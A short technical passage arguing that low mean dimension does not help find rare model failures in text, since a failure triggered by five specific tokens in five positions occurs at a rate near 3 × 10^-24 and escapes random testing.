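Even a low mean dimension might not help much with text. Suppose a model fails only when five particular tokens appear in five particular positions, and every position is equally likely to hold any of 50,000 tokens. The failure indicator has a mean dimension of about 5, however long the prompt is. The failure rate is about 3 × 10^-24, so random testing would practically never find the failure.
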